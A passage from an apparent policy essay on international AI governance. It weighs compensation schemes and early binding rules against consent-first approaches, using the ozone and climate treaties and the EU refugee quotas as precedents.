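Compensating countries for following AI rules would be harder than paying them to replace a refrigerant, because the cost of replacing a refrigerant is fairly predictable, while nobody knows what a country would lose by going without a more capable model. The largest direct losses would also fall on rich technology companies and their investors, whom few voters would want to compensate. Countries without frontier developers might still join in return for cheap access to chips and existing models.

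Money rarely satisfies people whose objection is about who decides. The EU offered member states €6,000 for each relocated asylum seeker they accepted, but Hungary and Poland accepted none. A global fund would therefore probably do more to win consent from Kenya than from the United States or China.

### Strong authority early, or consent first?

Supporters of early action argue that waiting makes a rule harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues give several reasons:

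- Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control everyone who runs it and not just those who train new ones.
- AI chips are spreading, which makes them harder to track, and governments may start to build secret data centres.
- If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, it will be 27 times smaller after three years (3³). Inspectors would have to watch far more computers to get the same protection.

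Another argument for creating an international body early is that many people have not made up their minds about AI. Mikulaschek found that EU decisions attracted some support simply because the EU had adopted them. A body that acted before parties took sides might gain support in the same way, at least among people who trusted it. An agency founded after a campaign against it would start at a disadvantage.

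The opposing view is that strong rules weaken without consent. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. Negotiators agreed on such a treaty in Kyoto that December, and the United States never ratified it. EU ministers adopted the refugee quotas 13 days after the Commission proposed them, and the EU ended up without compulsory relocation.

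Protection of the ozone layer began with a weak agreement, a 1985 convention that committed governments to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. Two years later they agreed to halve CFCs, and by 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop production by 1996. But a weak start does not always lead to strong rules. Governments adopted a similar convention on climate change in 1992, and global emissions are far higher today. One important difference is that replacing CFCs cost less than expected. If AI becomes more valuable each year, governments will probably have to give up more to accept limits on it.

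Countries took seven years to get from the ozone convention to an agreement on a final deadline for CFCs, which could be too long for AI. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, it would fall about 2,200-fold in seven years. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty they propose does not exist, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

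Finke proposes a different compromise, with limits from the first day and negotiations about when to relax them. That addresses the danger of delay, but governments would still have to persuade their parliaments and voters to accept the limits. Finke thinks public support for them is plausible in the United States and the United Kingdom. If so, seeking consent might not take long there.

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The proposal would require public agreement to lift the ban but not to impose it. Supporters can reply that a ban leaves people roughly where they are, while superintelligence might be impossible to undo. This is a good argument for a temporary limit, but a weaker one for a ban lasting the decades that Scher and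 colleagues think may be necessary, because it would eventually bind many voters who were not yet born when it began.
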